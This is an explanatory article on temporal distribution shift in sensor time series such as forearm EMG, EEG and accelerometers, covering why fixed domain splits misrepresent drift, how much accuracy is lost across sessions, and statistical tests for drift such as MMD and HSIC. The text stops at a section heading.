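# Temporal distribution shift in sequential data, and why benchmarks with fixed domain splits misrepresent it

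## What is temporal distribution shift?

Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in the statistics of a recorded signal. Suppose someone wears a bracelet on the forearm that measures the small voltages of working muscles (electromyography, or EMG), and repeatedly bends the wrist back and relaxes it for several minutes. Every repetition carries the same label, "wrist extension", but the readings from the last minute may be stronger or noisier than those from the first. A program that learned the gesture from the early readings then has to recognise it in somewhat different readings.

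Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used such recordings in *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*. The data came from 36 people who made static hand gestures while wearing a bracelet with eight sensors spaced evenly around the forearm. In *DIVERSIFY*, an extended version of the same work, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported that their algorithm sorted the first person's wrist extensions into more than one group. They took this as a sign that the distribution of a single activity can change.

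A signal is a series of measurements over time, here eight voltages at each instant. Researchers usually cut a recording into windows, short stretches of fixed length, and treat each window as one example. For the forearm data, Lu and colleagues used windows of 200 readings and started a new one every 100 readings, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025), a benchmark that includes the same data, lists the sampling rate as 1,000 readings per second, so each window lasts a fifth of a second. With eight sensors, each window contains 8 × 200 = 1,600 numbers.

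Write x for a window, y for its class (the gesture the classifier has to name) and s for the subject, the person who made it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of window and class. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y) = P(x) P(y | x)

Here P(y) is how common each gesture is, and P(x | y) is the distribution of windows for a given gesture. P(x) is the distribution of windows across all gestures combined, and P(y | x) is the probability of each gesture given the window. A classifier has to estimate P(y | x), or at least find the gesture with the highest probability.

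### Stationary and non-stationary signals

A signal is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of its readings at any set of times t₁, …, tₙ stays the same when all the times are shifted by the same amount. Wide-sense stationarity requires a constant mean, a finite variance, and a covariance between any two readings that depends only on the time between them. A strictly stationary signal with finite variance is also wide-sense stationary, but a wide-sense stationary signal may not be strictly stationary, because the shape of its distribution can change while its mean and covariances stay the same. A signal that doesn't meet one of these definitions is non-stationary in that sense.

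Two windows from a stationary recording will differ, sometimes by a lot, so a visible difference between early and late windows does not establish a shift without a statistical test. Stationarity also does not require different people's signals to be alike. If each person's signal stays constant at a random level, the process is strictly stationary even though no two people's recordings look the same.

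The troublesome kind of non-stationarity is the change in a signal's statistics that remains when the activity is held fixed. Non-stationarity of the raw recording is also too broad a definition, because it includes changes the classifier is supposed to detect. For example, the signal's statistics change a great deal when someone clenches a fist for ten seconds and then rests for ten.

### Change within one class and one person

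Temporal shift in the strict sense is therefore a change with time t in

P_t(x | y, s),

the distribution of windows x for a fixed class y and a fixed subject s. In words: the same person does the same thing, and the windows come from a different distribution at one time than at another. Lu and colleagues describe temporal shift in nearly these terms in the DIVERSIFY paper, though without the formula.

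*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) defines drift as statistical dependence between data and time. Requiring only that P_t and P_u differ for some pair of times t and u would also count differences confined to an instant so brief that no sample ever falls into it. For drift in the strict sense, the condition becomes that x and t are dependent given y and s. This means that even if you already know the gesture and the person, learning when the window was recorded still gives you information about what it looks like.

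The closest measure in the general literature on drift is in *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017), under the name "conditioned marginal covariate drift". For two periods t and u it is

Σ_y ½[P_t(y) + P_u(y)] · ½ Σ_x |P_t(x | y) − P_u(x | y)|.

Half the inner sum is the distance between the distributions of one class's windows in the two periods. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The outer sum averages these distances, giving common classes more weight. This quantity holds the class fixed but not the person. If a laboratory records five people in the morning and five others in the afternoon, the quantity can be large even though nobody's signal has changed, which is why the definition above includes s.

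Between-subject shift is a difference between people doing the same thing, P(x | y, s₁) ≠ P(x | y, s₂). Lu and colleagues call it "spatial" shift, though it need not involve space. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, draws much the same contrast with a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's health. Wrist size and hair vary from person to person, and a predictor that relies on these features will do badly on new wearers. Heart rate changes within one wearer, and is lower during sleep at night than during the day. A predictor that relies on the time of day may raise a false alarm when the wearer works at night.

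In the smartwatch case, the amount of temporal shift also depends on the choice of classes. If the classes are "healthy" and "unwell", a healthy person's heart rate has a different distribution at 3 a.m. than at noon, which is temporal shift in the strict sense. If the classes are "asleep" and "awake", most of that change is a difference between classes, and perhaps little shift remains.

### When a change in the inputs matters

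The wider literature sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the class proportions P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same.
- Concept drift, in its narrow sense, is a change in P(y | x), so that the same window now points to a different class, or points to the old one less surely.

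Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change over time in the joint distribution. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) calls a change in P(y | x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. The DIVERSIFY paper uses "label shift" in a different sense, to mean that the test data contain classes absent from training. The categories also overlap. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out that a change in one factor brings a change in at least one other, because the factors multiply to the same joint distribution.

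Temporal shift in the strict sense cannot be pure label shift, because label shift leaves P(x | y) unchanged. It can be either of the other two kinds of shift, and it may or may not harm a classifier.

Suppose the classifier gets a single number per window, the strength of the muscle signal, and has to tell a relaxed hand from a fist, with both equally common. Early in the recording, a relaxed hand gives values spread evenly between 1 and 3, and a fist gives values between 6 and 8. The classifier learns a cutoff of 5 and makes no errors. Later, the values for a relaxed hand are unchanged, but the values for a fist have drifted. Here are three possible drifts, each with its drift score from the formula above.

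| Strength of a fist, late | Drift score | Errors with cutoff at 5 | Fewest errors with any cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

The score is the same in every row because the early and late fists never overlap (distance 1), the relaxed hand does not move (distance 0), and the two classes count equally. The effects on the classifier differ, however. With fists at 8 to 10, the fist windows have moved further from the cutoff, so the classifier still labels them correctly. With fists at 3.5 to 4.5, it misses every fist, though a cutoff of 3.2 would have worked both early and late. The early data gave no reason to prefer 3.2 to 5, but a more robust training method might prevent this sort of failure. With fists at 2 to 4, some fists give the same readings as a relaxed hand. A reading of 2.5 used to come only from a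 relaxed hand and is now equally likely to come from either gesture. This is concept drift, and no fixed cutoff on this one number can avoid the resulting errors.

So how much accuracy a classifier loses from a shift in P_t(x | y, s) depends on where the windows move relative to the classifier's boundary and the other classes, not just on the size of the shift. A good case for worrying about temporal shift needs evidence both that the signal changes and that the change reduces the classifier's accuracy.

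### Domains and how researchers test across them

A domain is a set of examples treated as coming from one distribution, and a domain label identifies which domain an example belongs to. The label might be a person, a device, a position on the body or a whole dataset. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

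The standard set-up for studying distribution shift comes from image recognition. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a learner that gets labelled data from several training domains and must then predict well on another domain from which it has seen no examples, labelled or unlabelled. Some assumption has to connect the domains, usually that a relation between certain features and the class holds in all of them. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues note that if nothing connects the test domain to the training data, random guessing is as good as any other method.

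Ordinary training pools the n training examples, regardless of domain, and fits a predictor f to minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Many OOD algorithms also use the domain labels. CORAL, for example, pushes the means and covariances of the learned features to match across domains, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains where the error is largest. ERM is the baseline for these algorithms. On seven image datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as or better than the specialised methods.

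The usual test, called leave-one-domain-out testing, trains on all domains but one, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. For the forearm data, HAROOD has four domains of nine people each, so each run trains on 27 people and tests on the other nine. In HAROOD's "cross-time" version, Lu and colleagues cut each recording into chronological segments and use those as the four domains. Both are fixed splits, meaning that somebody chose the domains before training began. The split by person tests for between-subject shift, and the split by time is meant to test for change over time.

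Every training method also requires choosing settings, such as the learning rate, and often a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). This is called model selection, and it is difficult here because experimenters should not use data from the test domain to choose. HAROOD covers two approaches.

In training-domain validation, researchers set aside part of each training domain, commonly 20%, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This method uses no data from the test domain, but it works well only to the extent that the test domain resembles the training domains, and domain generalization assumes that it may not.

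Oracle selection picks the model that does best on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results but do not accept them as a valid benchmark, since a real user would have no labelled test data to choose with. They also limited each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not allow early stopping based on the results. Oracle scores are best read as an estimate of what a method could reach with lucky settings. In HAROOD they were nearly 2 percentage points higher than scores from training-domain validation. That gap is small, but claimed improvements in this field are often small too, so comparing one method's oracle score with another's validation score is of little use.

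### The claim about fixed splits

All of this assumes that the domains are given. In the DIVERSIFY paper, Lu and colleagues objected that nobody can specify them reliably for change over time. They wrote that temporal shifts are "often latent, dynamic, and variable", which makes it difficult to split the data beforehand and makes manual splits based on prior knowledge inaccurate. The 2022 version already distinguished temporal from spatial shift but didn't contain this phrase. Both versions use the argument to motivate an algorithm, also called DIVERSIFY, that looks for the domains by itself.

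"Latent" means that no recorded label marks the domains. Lu and colleagues picture the training data as a mixture of K hidden distributions,

P(x, y) = π₁P¹(x, y) + … + π_K P^K(x, y),

where the weights πᵢ sum to 1 and nobody knows which window came from which component. Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, a survey of the field, use the same picture. Time itself is usually not hidden, since a recording keeps its windows in order. What is missing is any mark of where one distribution gives way to another.

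"Dynamic" means that the distribution keeps changing during the recording. Domains in image recognition are static by comparison. In one common benchmark of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 degrees and so on, each image has a single fixed angle. The mixture formula does not really capture change over time, because it has no t. It can represent which distributions occur and how often, but not their order or whether one gradually changes into the next. If the change is gradual, any boundary between two domains is to some extent arbitrary.

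The meaning of "variable" is less clear, because Lu and colleagues never define it. It could be little more than a synonym for "dynamic". A more informative reading is that the shift itself differs from case to case. For example, one person's signal might change early and another's late, or the signal for wrist extension might drift while the signal for a fist does not. If so, a split that suits one recording will be wrong for the next.

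These three words don't necessarily imply "inaccurate". Cutting every recording into four equal periods requires no knowledge of hidden boundaries, and this crude division may catch most of the change if signals mostly drift slowly in one direction. If they jump at unpredictable moments, or drift away and come back, it may mix quite different windows within each period. Division by person, by contrast, keeps each person's early and late windows under a single label however the signal changes.

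## Why does one person's signal for the same activity change over time, and by how much?

Electrodes on the skin pick up the body's activity only after it has passed through tissue, skin and the contact itself. A common simplified model, both for EMG and for electroencephalography (EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp), is

x(t) = A u(t) + n(t).

Here u(t) is the activity of the sources, such as muscle fibres or groups of brain cells, A is a matrix describing how strongly each source reaches each electrode, and n(t) is noise. For a fixed class and subject, the distribution of windows can shift because the person produces different activity (u), because the electrodes sit or conduct differently (A), or because the noise changes (n). For example, muscle fatigue changes u, while an electrode sliding by a centimetre changes A even if the muscle's activity stays the same.

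### Muscle activity

Fatigue lowers the frequencies in a muscle's electrical signal. During a sustained contraction, electrical impulses travel more and more slowly along the muscle fibres. Each impulse takes longer to pass under the electrode, so its waveform stretches in time and its frequencies fall. If the speed drops from 4 to 3.2 metres per second and the waveform otherwise keeps its shape, every frequency falls by 20%, and a peak at 100 Hz moves to 80 Hz. The signal often gets stronger too, because the nervous system activates more fibres to hold the same force. These changes are gradual, and rest reverses much of their effect, so they can recur with each bout of work.

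Exercise may affect later sessions as well. *Effects of Exercise on the Inter-Session Accuracy of sEMG-Based Hand Gesture Recognition* used biceps circumference as a measure of the muscle's state and found that accuracy between sessions was lower when the circumference had increased more (p = 0.028). Exercise also tires the muscle, so the increase in circumference may accompany the drop in accuracy without causing it.

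Sweat wets the contact between skin and electrode and lowers its resistance, which changes the noise and sometimes the strength of the signal. Enough sweat can also form a conducting bridge between neighbouring electrodes, which makes their signals more alike. *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026) lists drier or wetter skin, electrode movement and a different elbow position as possible reasons why a gesture decoder does worse after the wearer takes the electrodes off and puts them back on.

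The effect of electrode movement depends on the layout. The review *Causes of Performance Degradation in Non-invasive Electromyographic Pattern Recognition* describes an early experiment with only two electrodes, one over the biceps and one over the triceps, in which shifts of up to 2 cm had little effect on telling five classes apart. The review suggests that the distance between the electrodes explains the result. A forearm bracelet is more sensitive to shifts. On an arm 24 cm around, eight evenly spaced sensors sit 3 cm apart, so a 3 cm twist moves every sensor to its neighbour's old position. The review also notes that electrode shift, unlike fatigue, has no physiological signature. Researchers mostly infer it from a fall in accuracy, which other disturbances can also cause.

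Arm posture can change both u and A. *Current Trends and Confounding Factors in Myoelectric Control* explains that the muscle activity needed to hold a limb up against gravity depends on the limb's position, and that moving the limb takes more activity still. Making a fist at shoulder height therefore involves more muscle activity than making one on the table. Muscles also slide under the skin as the elbow bends or the forearm turns, which changes what each electrode picks up. Posture can change suddenly, and the same postures recur.

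### Brain activity

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) attributes drift in one person's EEG to changes in attention, vigilance and fatigue, to electrode placement and impedance (resistance to alternating current), and to muscle and eye movements.

Alertness affects rhythms that many decoders rely on. In motor imagery, a common test task, a person imagines closing the left or the right hand. This weakens a rhythm of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second over the motor area on the opposite side of the brain, and the decoder compares the two sides. Relaxation and drowsiness change the power in an overlapping band, whichever hand the person imagines closing. Alertness can decline gradually over an hour, but it also fluctuates.

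Learning usually takes longer. People who are new to motor imagery try different ways of imagining the movement, and may settle on one that gives a clearer pattern. This change is a temporal shift in the strict sense, but it could make the classes easier to separate, at least for a decoder that has seen the new pattern.

A cap that sits slightly further forward than last time changes A for all electrodes at once. The change is sudden and lasts until somebody adjusts the cap. Conductive gel, by contrast, dries out slowly during a recording, which raises the impedance.

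### Motion sensors

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes fixed to its case, including the effect of gravity. A simple model of its readings is

x(t) = R (a(t) − g) + b(t) + n(t),

where a is the acceleration of the body part, g is gravity, R is the rotation from the room's axes to those of the sensor, and b is an offset.

People change a(t) by walking differently. A tired walker may take shorter or slower steps, and new shoes, a heavy bag or a sore knee can alter the gait from one day to the next. The strap can also slip, either suddenly or gradually over an afternoon, which changes R. If the sensor turns by 10 degrees about a horizontal axis, a sensor axis that used to be level measures 9.8 × sin 10° ≈ 1.7 m/s² of gravity, even while the wearer stands still.

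Sensor drift changes b(t), often because the device warms up. In an accelerometer, drift usually has a much smaller effect than a turned strap. In a gyroscope, which measures speed of rotation, the effect depends on how the classifier uses the readings. An offset of 0.1 degrees per second hardly matters in a window of a few seconds, but a program that adds up the readings to track an angle will be off by 6 degrees after a minute. Drift is worse in some other sensors, notably chemical gas sensors, which drift over months.

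### Three time scales

| Time scale | Causes in the person | Causes in the measurement | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a recording | Fatigue, falling alertness, changes of posture or pace | Sweat, drying gel, slipping strap, warming sensor | Mostly gradual; posture changes and slips are sudden; posture and alertness recur |
| Between sessions on one day | Exercise, time of day, practice | Refitted electrodes, cap or strap | Sudden at the refit; time-of-day effects recur |
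| Between days | Sleep, learning, training, injury | Another refit, skin condition, ageing sensor | Sudden at the refit; learning and ageing are gradual |

Datasets normally number their sessions, so the two longer time scales are at least labeled in the records. Drift within a recording usually has no such label, although it can be strong. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, write that a decoder can predict with high accuracy when in a session a snippet of EEG was recorded, even after preprocessing. Such drift does not necessarily harm recognition, though.

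For EMG, refitting the electrodes may matter more than the passage of time. *An EMG Gesture Recognition System with Flexible High-Density Sensors* (2018) tested three men with a dense electrode array. For the first man, accuracy was 99.4% 30 minutes after training, with the array still in place, and 91.0% after 24 hours, when the experimenters had reapplied the array in roughly the same position. A week later, they turned the array to a different orientation and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy within that session was 99.6%, so the new position was no worse than the old one, and the earlier drop came from the mismatch between training and test.

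*Studying the control of non invasive prosthetic hands over large time spans* (2015), a four-day pilot study, found a similar step. The classifier recognised 14 or 15 postures right after training and about 10 on later days, with no relevant difference between one, two and three days. Steady drift should have made the third day worse than the first. Some evidence also suggests that the way people use their muscles is fairly stable. *Inter-session variability of muscle synergies during upper limb elevation movements* compared patterns of muscle coordination on two days and found a similarity of 0.86 for the dominant arm and 0.78 for the other, against about 0.48 for random patterns. This support is only indirect, because the study measured arm raising rather than hand gestures.

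None of this cleanly separates the effect of time from that of refitting the electrodes. Doing so would require people to keep the same electrodes on for days, or to take them off and put them straight back on. Most studies are better described as measuring the effect of a new session.

### The cost of a new session in EMG

The standard dataset for this question is NinaPro DB6, which Palermo, Cognolato and colleagues introduced in *Repeatability of grasp recognition for robotic hand prosthesis control* (2017). Ten people without amputations performed seven grasps, twelve times each, twice a day for five days. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) reports that the participants wore fourteen electrodes around the forearm, held each grasp for four seconds and rested for four. Palermo and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 27% lower when training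 and test data came from different recordings than when they came from the same recording.

More modern methods still perform much worse on data from a different day. Odeyemi and Zhang used two DB6 sessions per person, recorded on different days with the electrodes reapplied. They trained on most repetitions from the first session, then tested on the remaining ones and on the whole second session. Each repetition's prediction was a majority vote over its windows. Their main measure was macro-F1, a score that combines missed and false detections for each gesture and is then averaged over gestures (1 is perfect). From the first session to the second, it fell from 0.978 to 0.688 for a neural network with 3.3 million parameters, and from 0.861 to 0.540 for a traditional classifier fitted to each person separately. Without the vote, the network's accuracy on single windows fell from 84.7% to 55.0%.

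The drop in the network's score varied widely between participants. The score fell only from 0.969 to 0.907 for one participant, but from 0.941 to 0.446 for another. With ten participants, the average drop could easily have been quite different in another group.

Two further experiments in the same paper hint at what changes between sessions. The network rescales each channel using that channel's recent values. When Odeyemi and Zhang removed this step, the accuracy lost between sessions rose only from 0.290 to 0.296, so differences in signal strength were probably not the main problem. They also matched the means and variances of the network's internal features in the new session to those in the old one. Every participant benefited, but the average gain was 0.029, a tenth of the loss. If a new session merely shifted and stretched each feature, this adjustment should have recovered most of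 the accuracy. Brief retraining on one labelled repetition from the new session gained just as little.

Training on more than one day doesn't easily solve the problem either. *Understanding Spike Encoding across IoT Sensing Modalities* (2026) trained one network on the first two days of DB6 and tested it on the third day of the same ten people. Average accuracy on 0.2-second windows was 47.0% with the plain signal and 48.4% with the best encoding of it. There is no same-day score to compare these figures with, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost. They also aren't comparable with the 55.0% above, because the windows and data processing differ.

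### The cost of a new session in EEG

*A large EEG dataset for studying cross-session variability in motor imagery* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes recordings from 25 people who had never done motor imagery with EEG equipment. Each person attended five sessions, two or three days apart, and imagined grasping with the left or right hand about 100 times per session. With a separate model for each person, the best of five methods reached 68.8% accuracy when trained and tested within the same session. When the models were trained on the first session and tested on the other four, accuracy was 53.7%, not significantly different from chance. Accuracy was much higher for some people, and one reached 90% in one later session.

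The 15-point gap probably overstates the effect of a new day. For the within-session test, Ma and colleagues split each session's trials at random, so test trials were mixed in with training trials and the test captured little of the drift within the session. Also, the best method within sessions was not the best across sessions.

Tao and Chen (2026), in *Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?*, made a fairer comparison with data from 54 people who did the same kind of task on two days. Each day had two runs of 100 trials. They trained decoders on the first run of either day 1 or day 2 and tested both versions on the second run of day 2, so the person, the test trials and the amount of training data were the same. One traditional decoder scored 69.2% after same-day training and 65.1% after training on the earlier day. Another scored 70.9% and 68.1%. These losses of about 3 to 4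 points are much smaller than the loss in the study by Ma and colleagues, and they exclude any accuracy that both versions lost to drift within day 2.

Other studies also found modest losses. In *Convolutional Neural Network for Multi-Category Rapid Serial Visual Presentation BCI*, three people looked for cars in a rapid stream of images, and a neural network lost 2 to 5 points when its training data came from another day. *Local and global convolutional transformer-based motor imagery EEG classification* found no significant difference between within-session and cross-session accuracy on two datasets, one of them with 54 people. That result counts against a large loss, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

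On harder tasks, accuracy can have little room to fall before it reaches chance. Ravishankar and colleagues recorded four people writing the letters L, V, O and W, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For the participant with the best results, a small network reached 45% accuracy when its training data included part of every session. When they left a whole session out of training, accuracy on that session was between 33% and 43%. Some of that loss may come from having less training data, as one of the four sessions held more than half of this person's trials. For imagined writing, no decoder beat chance on a session left out of its training data.

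The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of what the decoder had learned. The largest losses here are in EMG with refitted electrodes, but the tasks and measures differ too much to rank the two signals by loss.

### Does training on very many people help?

A model trained on thousands of people might handle changes in sensor placement better, because it has also seen thousands of slightly different placements. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (2025), by Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues at Meta, is the largest test of this idea. It describes a wristband with 16 EMG channels and defines a session as one period of wearing the band. Participants took the band off and moved it slightly between sessions on the same day, so a new session meant a new placement but not necessarily a new day.

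The researchers first trained separate models for each of 100 people, using two, three or four of that person's sessions, and tested them on another session from the same person. The share of missed gestures fell substantially with each added session. Models tested on a different person did much worse and improved little with extra sessions, so in these data the signal differed more between people than between sessions from the same person.

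They then trained generic models for everyone. For nine gestures, their fitted curve gives an error on new people of about 20% with 40 training participants and about 8% with 4,800. Every new person also brings a new band placement, so if the total error is below 10%, a new placement cannot add more than 10 points of error on average. This bound covers only confusions between gestures, because the error measure ignores gestures the model missed. With each successive layer of the network, the type of gesture accounted for more of the variation, and sensitivity to person and placement fell or at least did not rise.

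This is good evidence that large and varied training data can make a decoder robust to refitting. It is weaker evidence about change over days or weeks, because the main tests of the generic models used new people rather than testing the same people early and late.

The nearest equivalents in EEG are foundation models, networks pretrained on large collections of mostly unlabelled recordings and then reused for many tasks. Tao and Chen tested three in their two-day comparison. They froze each network, trained a shared layer on other people's data, and then fitted a small "adapter" to each user. The table gives accuracy on the second day.

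| Model | No data from the user | Adapter from day 1 | Adapter from day 2 | Loss from using day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 70.0% | 70.1% | 71.7% | 1.6 points |
| REVE | 78.0% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 0.8 points |
| LaBraM | 76.4% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 0.3 points |

These losses are smaller than the 3 to 4 points the traditional decoders lost, and LaBraM's was not statistically significant. But the adapters had less to lose, since they added only about 2 points even on the same day, and the CBraMod adapter from day 1 added almost nothing on day 2. The more impressive result is in the first column, where LaBraM, without any data from the user, beat the better traditional decoder by more than 5 points. That decoder had trained on the user's own data from the same day, while LaBraM's pretraining did not include this dataset at all. Large-scale training seems to help mostly by making the user's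 earlier session less necessary. This comparison does not show whether the shared model itself does worse on a person's second day than on the first.

Larger models don't always perform better. On the handwriting task of Ravishankar and colleagues, the small network averaged 41% across the four participants, while the best foundation model reached 32% even after full retraining. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* reports that on DB6, OTIS and MOMENT, two large general-purpose time-series models, do well within a session but remain sensitive to the change of day.

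It's also unclear whether the number of people in the training data is what matters. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied EEG decoders on nine datasets and found that accuracy depended on the total amount of training data, not on how it was divided between people and trials. Decoders that kept updating during use also consistently outperformed fixed ones, which suggests that pretraining had left some of the shift uncorrected.

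Recent benchmarks of EEG foundation models mostly do not test how one person's signal changes over time. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) prioritizes transfer to new people, and *EEG-Bench* (2025) uses only cross-person tests for its clinical tasks. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) also includes within-person tests, in which the model gets a few labelled examples from that person. A high rank on transfer to new people is weak evidence that a model calibrated for someone today will still work for them next week.

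## How can real change over time be told from chance variation?

The idea that one person's activity can contain several latent distributions is based partly on a plot of one person walking. Lu and colleagues ran their algorithm on USC-HAD, a dataset of everyday movements, and it assigned one subject's walking windows to more than one latent distribution. As with the wrist extensions, they took this as evidence of temporal shift.

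USC-HAD (Zhang and Sawchuk, 2012) is a sensible place to look for such a change. Its 14 participants wore a motion sensor in a phone pouch on the right hip, and each did five trials of each of 12 activities, on different days and at various places indoors and outdoors. At the sensor's top rate of 100 readings per second, a window of 200 readings lasts two seconds, or roughly two strides.

But the plot alone is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues tried between 2 and 10 groups and kept the number that gave the best accuracy, so a single group was never an option. The algorithm also makes the groups differ as much as possible. A procedure like this will find groups even in data that have none. If a large sample from a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is divided into the two most compact groups, the dividing line falls at the mean and the group averages are about 1.6 apart.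 This difference would be highly significant in an ordinary t-test, because the test assumes that the groups were formed without using the values.

Even if the walking windows fall into natural groups, the groups may have nothing to do with time. They could reflect where in the stride each window starts, since a curve that starts as the right heel lands looks different from one that starts half a stride later. They could also reflect turns, but only if the plot pools the separate classes that Zhang and Sawchuk recorded for walking straight ahead, in left-hand circles and in right-hand circles. Lu and colleagues' phrase "walking activities" doesn't make clear whether it does. If the groups instead correspond to days, perhaps because the pouch sat at a slightly different angle each time, they would show temporal shift in the strict sense.

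Lu and colleagues leave the meaning of the groups to future work, and in an appendix they call the latent distribution "just a notion" that helps explain the method. Checking what the groups represent would be fairly easy, since Zhang and Sawchuk stored a date and trial number with every recording. Groups that alternate every second or two within a trial would suggest strides, and groups that match the dates would suggest a change between days.

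The algorithm's good test scores don't show that its groupings reflect real change either. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) discusses a similar inference about drift detectors, programs that watch a stream of data and trigger retraining when it seems to change. A classifier can do better with a detector than without one even if the detector found no real drift, though people tend to conclude from the improvement that it did. Detectors that raise more alarms also trigger retraining more often, and frequent retraining helps whenever recent data resemble the data that come next. A grouping could likewise improve a classifier without corresponding to anything that changed.

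### Drift as dependence on time

What the plot lacks is a link between the groups and time. Drift, as defined earlier, is dependence between the data and time. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*, built a detector that tests for it directly, by checking whether a window X and its time T satisfy

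P(X, T) ≠ P(X) P(T).

For temporal shift in the strict sense, the windows must all come from one class and one subject.

The theory behind it appeared a year earlier in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, where Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, data depend on time if and only if there are two periods with different best-fitting fixed models. Such dependence also implies that the pooled data before some moment have a different distribution from the pooled data after it.

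If a signal drifts, at least one split into "early" and "late" data will reveal the drift, but others may not. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a signal whose mean follows a sine wave. If each half of the recording covers a whole number of cycles, both halves have the same distribution, even though the mean keeps changing. A person who tires and recovers in regular bouts could produce a similar pattern.

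Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection ill-posed because the result depends on where the analyst cuts the data, and there is rarely a record of the true changes to check it against. In their example, the mean of a signal rises in steps from 0 to 10 while its standard deviation stays at 1. A cut in the middle gives two halves whose means differ by about 5, half the total rise. The gap between early and late averages can therefore understate the size of a drift. The choice of cut is less of a problem for deciding whether any drift occurred, because with a steady rise like this one, every cut shows a difference if there are enough data.

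### Comparing early and late windows

One way to test for dependence is to label the first half of one person's windows for one gesture "early" and the second half "late", train a classifier on some of the windows to tell the two labels apart, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two halves have the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%.

This is a two-sample test, which computes a statistic and then a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the two distributions are the same (*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, 2016). Here the statistic is the classifier's accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives its approximate distribution when there is no difference as normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n) for n independent test windows. With 400 test windows the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy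 of 55% is two standard deviations above chance, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The method needs a fair amount of data, because the windows used for training cannot also be used for testing. It can also miss subtle differences, because it only counts right and wrong answers.

*Intra-individual gait patterns across different time-scales* used a classifier in this way to tell apart sessions of the same person walking by their joint angles. Median accuracy was 82.8% for sessions separated by the shortest interval and between 98.1% and 100% for the three longer intervals. If sessions differed only at random, those close together would be as easy to tell apart as distant ones. The rise in accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that the gait changed over time, and much better evidence than the USC-HAD plot. Walking speed and step length did not differ significantly between sessions,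 so the change was probably in finer details of the movement.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions without training a classifier. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), which credits the measure to Gretton and colleagues, defines it for distributions P and Q as

MMD(P, Q) = sup { E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] : ‖f‖ ≤ 1 },

where X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and f ranges over a large family of functions. In words, MMD looks for the function whose average differs most between early and late windows. The condition ‖f‖ ≤ 1 limits the size and roughness of the function, since otherwise the difference could grow without limit.

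A kernel k(x, x′), which scores how similar two windows are, determines the family of functions. It also makes the calculation simple:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Here X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. The formula adds the average similarity among early windows to the average similarity among late windows, then subtracts twice the average similarity between early and late windows. To estimate it from n early and m late windows, one replaces each expectation with an average over pairs, excluding pairs of a window with itself. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

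MMD can therefore detect changes that do not affect the mean. Suppose the strength of a muscle signal is equally likely to be 4 or 6 early on, and 2 or 8 later. The mean is 5 in both periods. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/8), the average similarity is 0.80 within the early period, 0.51 within the late period and 0.37 between them, so MMD² = 0.80 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57.

Both methods need a cut between early and late. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which the DAWIDD detector uses, doesn't. For n windows it is

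HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H).

K contains the similarities between all pairs of windows, L contains the similarities between their times, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is a matrix that subtracts averages. HSIC is large when windows that are close in time look more alike than other pairs. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, DAWIDD makes fewer assumptions about the data and the drift than the other detectors in that survey. But windows that are close in time can look alike even in a signal without drift.

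### Why neighbouring windows break the tests

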